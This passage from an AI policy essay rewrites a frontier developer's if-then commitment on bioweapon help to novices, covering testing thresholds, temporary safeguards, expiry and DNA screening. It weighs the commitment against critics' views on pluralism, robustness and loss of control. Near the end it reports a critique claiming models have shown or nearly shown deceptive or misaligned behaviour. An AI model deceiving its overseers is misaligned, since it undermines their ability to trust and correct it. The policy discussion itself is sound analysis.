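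In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and the United States only one, a government AI institute. State laws have since added some duties for the largest developers. Plenty of work on this part of the commitment remained, and it required no agreement about bioweapons.

### The rewritten commitment

With these changes, the commitment looks like this:

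1. Whatever its models can do, a frontier developer tests them for help to novices, lets outsiders check the results and reports incidents. The government requires DNA suppliers to screen orders.
2. Safeguards start if tests can't rule out that a model would raise a novice's chance of success by more than 10 percentage points over what a determined attacker can already obtain. They also start if investigators find that the model gave significant help in a real attempt.
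3. The developer then filters detailed weapons advice, guards the weights and gives defenders early access. It doesn't publish the weights while the safeguards are in force. The government starts the extra defences it has already planned and funded.
4. The safeguards lapse after twelve months unless a large enough trial finds that the danger is real, or the developer has failed to arrange the trial. They end sooner if screening proves good enough. If the government has missed its own deadline, officials can extend them once and must explain why.

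This version is longer and uglier than Karnofsky's, and somebody has to choose its figures. The 10 points and twelve months are only illustrations. But a critic can now dispute a particular number or clause without rejecting the whole idea.

### Pluralism and robustness

Narayanan and Kapoor propose two tests for AI policy under uncertainty. Pluralism means preferring policies that people with a wide range of values can accept, and avoiding restrictions on freedom that people can reasonably reject. Robustness means preferring policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, even if their main assumptions are wrong.

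The testing and reporting duties do well on pluralism. The joint statement in Asterisk supports disclosure, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. Its signatories disagree about whether superintelligence is likely within a decade, so their agreement is good evidence that the duties don't depend on one view of AI. DNA screening should also do well, though the companies that sell DNA might want to be consulted.

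The temporary filter probably passes when a company imposes it on its own product. It will irritate biologists with legitimate questions, but they can apply for exemptions and know when it is due to end. The ban on publishing weights doesn't pass. An academic who needs the weights for research, or a small company that can't afford a closed model, loses something important because of a risk that the trial may later show to be small. Either can reasonably object, even if the ban turns out to be wise.

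How well the commitment holds up depends on which assumption fails. If the model does not help novices, the filter blocks some harmless questions for a year and then expires, while the screening still protects people from ordinary terrorists. If rivals catch up in two months instead of six, the filter becomes almost useless, but the screening does not. If AI becomes superintelligent, nothing in the commitment makes the AI harder to control, because the commitment leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of measures.

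The commitment is weakest if the government does nothing. The filter would then delay attackers, and the trial might show that the danger was real, but society would be no better prepared for the release of an equally capable open-weight model. Karnofsky's original has the same weakness, though it doesn't depend on a government keeping its promises. Guarding the weights is the developer's most robust safeguard. Karnofsky notes that many different threats call for it, possibly including some nobody has thought of yet.

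### Who would still refuse

Casado would probably oppose the temporary safeguards if a law required them, because they restrict a model for up to a year while researchers are still measuring its marginal risk. He might accept some of the testing duties, given his firm's interest in federal testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor have less to object to, since they recommend most of the measures. They would probably still object to the open-weight clause. However the commitment is worded, the developer has to choose between keeping that clause and winning over more critics by dropping it. Without the clause, anyone could remove the filter from a published model, so the developer's safeguards would protect only closed models.

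People who expect a much worse catastrophe would refuse for the opposite reason. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who study the danger of superintelligent AI. They believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They could support a rule about novices and weapons as a side issue, but they couldn't accept the same design for loss of control. A harm trigger is useless if the first failure kills everyone, and an expiry date makes sense only if people can recover from being wrong for a while.

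The AI Futures Project has a related reason for doubt, because a year-long trial is slow if AI progresses as fast as the group expects. But three of its people signed the joint statement in Asterisk, so they could presumably support the duties to test and report.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a different complaint, that people keep moving the threshold when they reach it. It argues that a commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and that companies should pause because models have now done this or come close. Nobody can check what people would have written in 2020, and an author who had foreseen how limited the early examples would be might have set a higher bar. But the suspicion is reasonable, and a commitment that comes up for renewal every year gives people a regular opportunity to weaken it.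 Publishing the renewal test before anyone knows the result would make that harder to do quietly.

Karnofsky wrote that the framework probably can't be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent, and that others will never find it useful to weigh a new technology's drawbacks and benefits in advance. The rewritten commitment has more to offer people between those positions, who think a model might be dangerous but would change their minds if a good trial showed otherwise.
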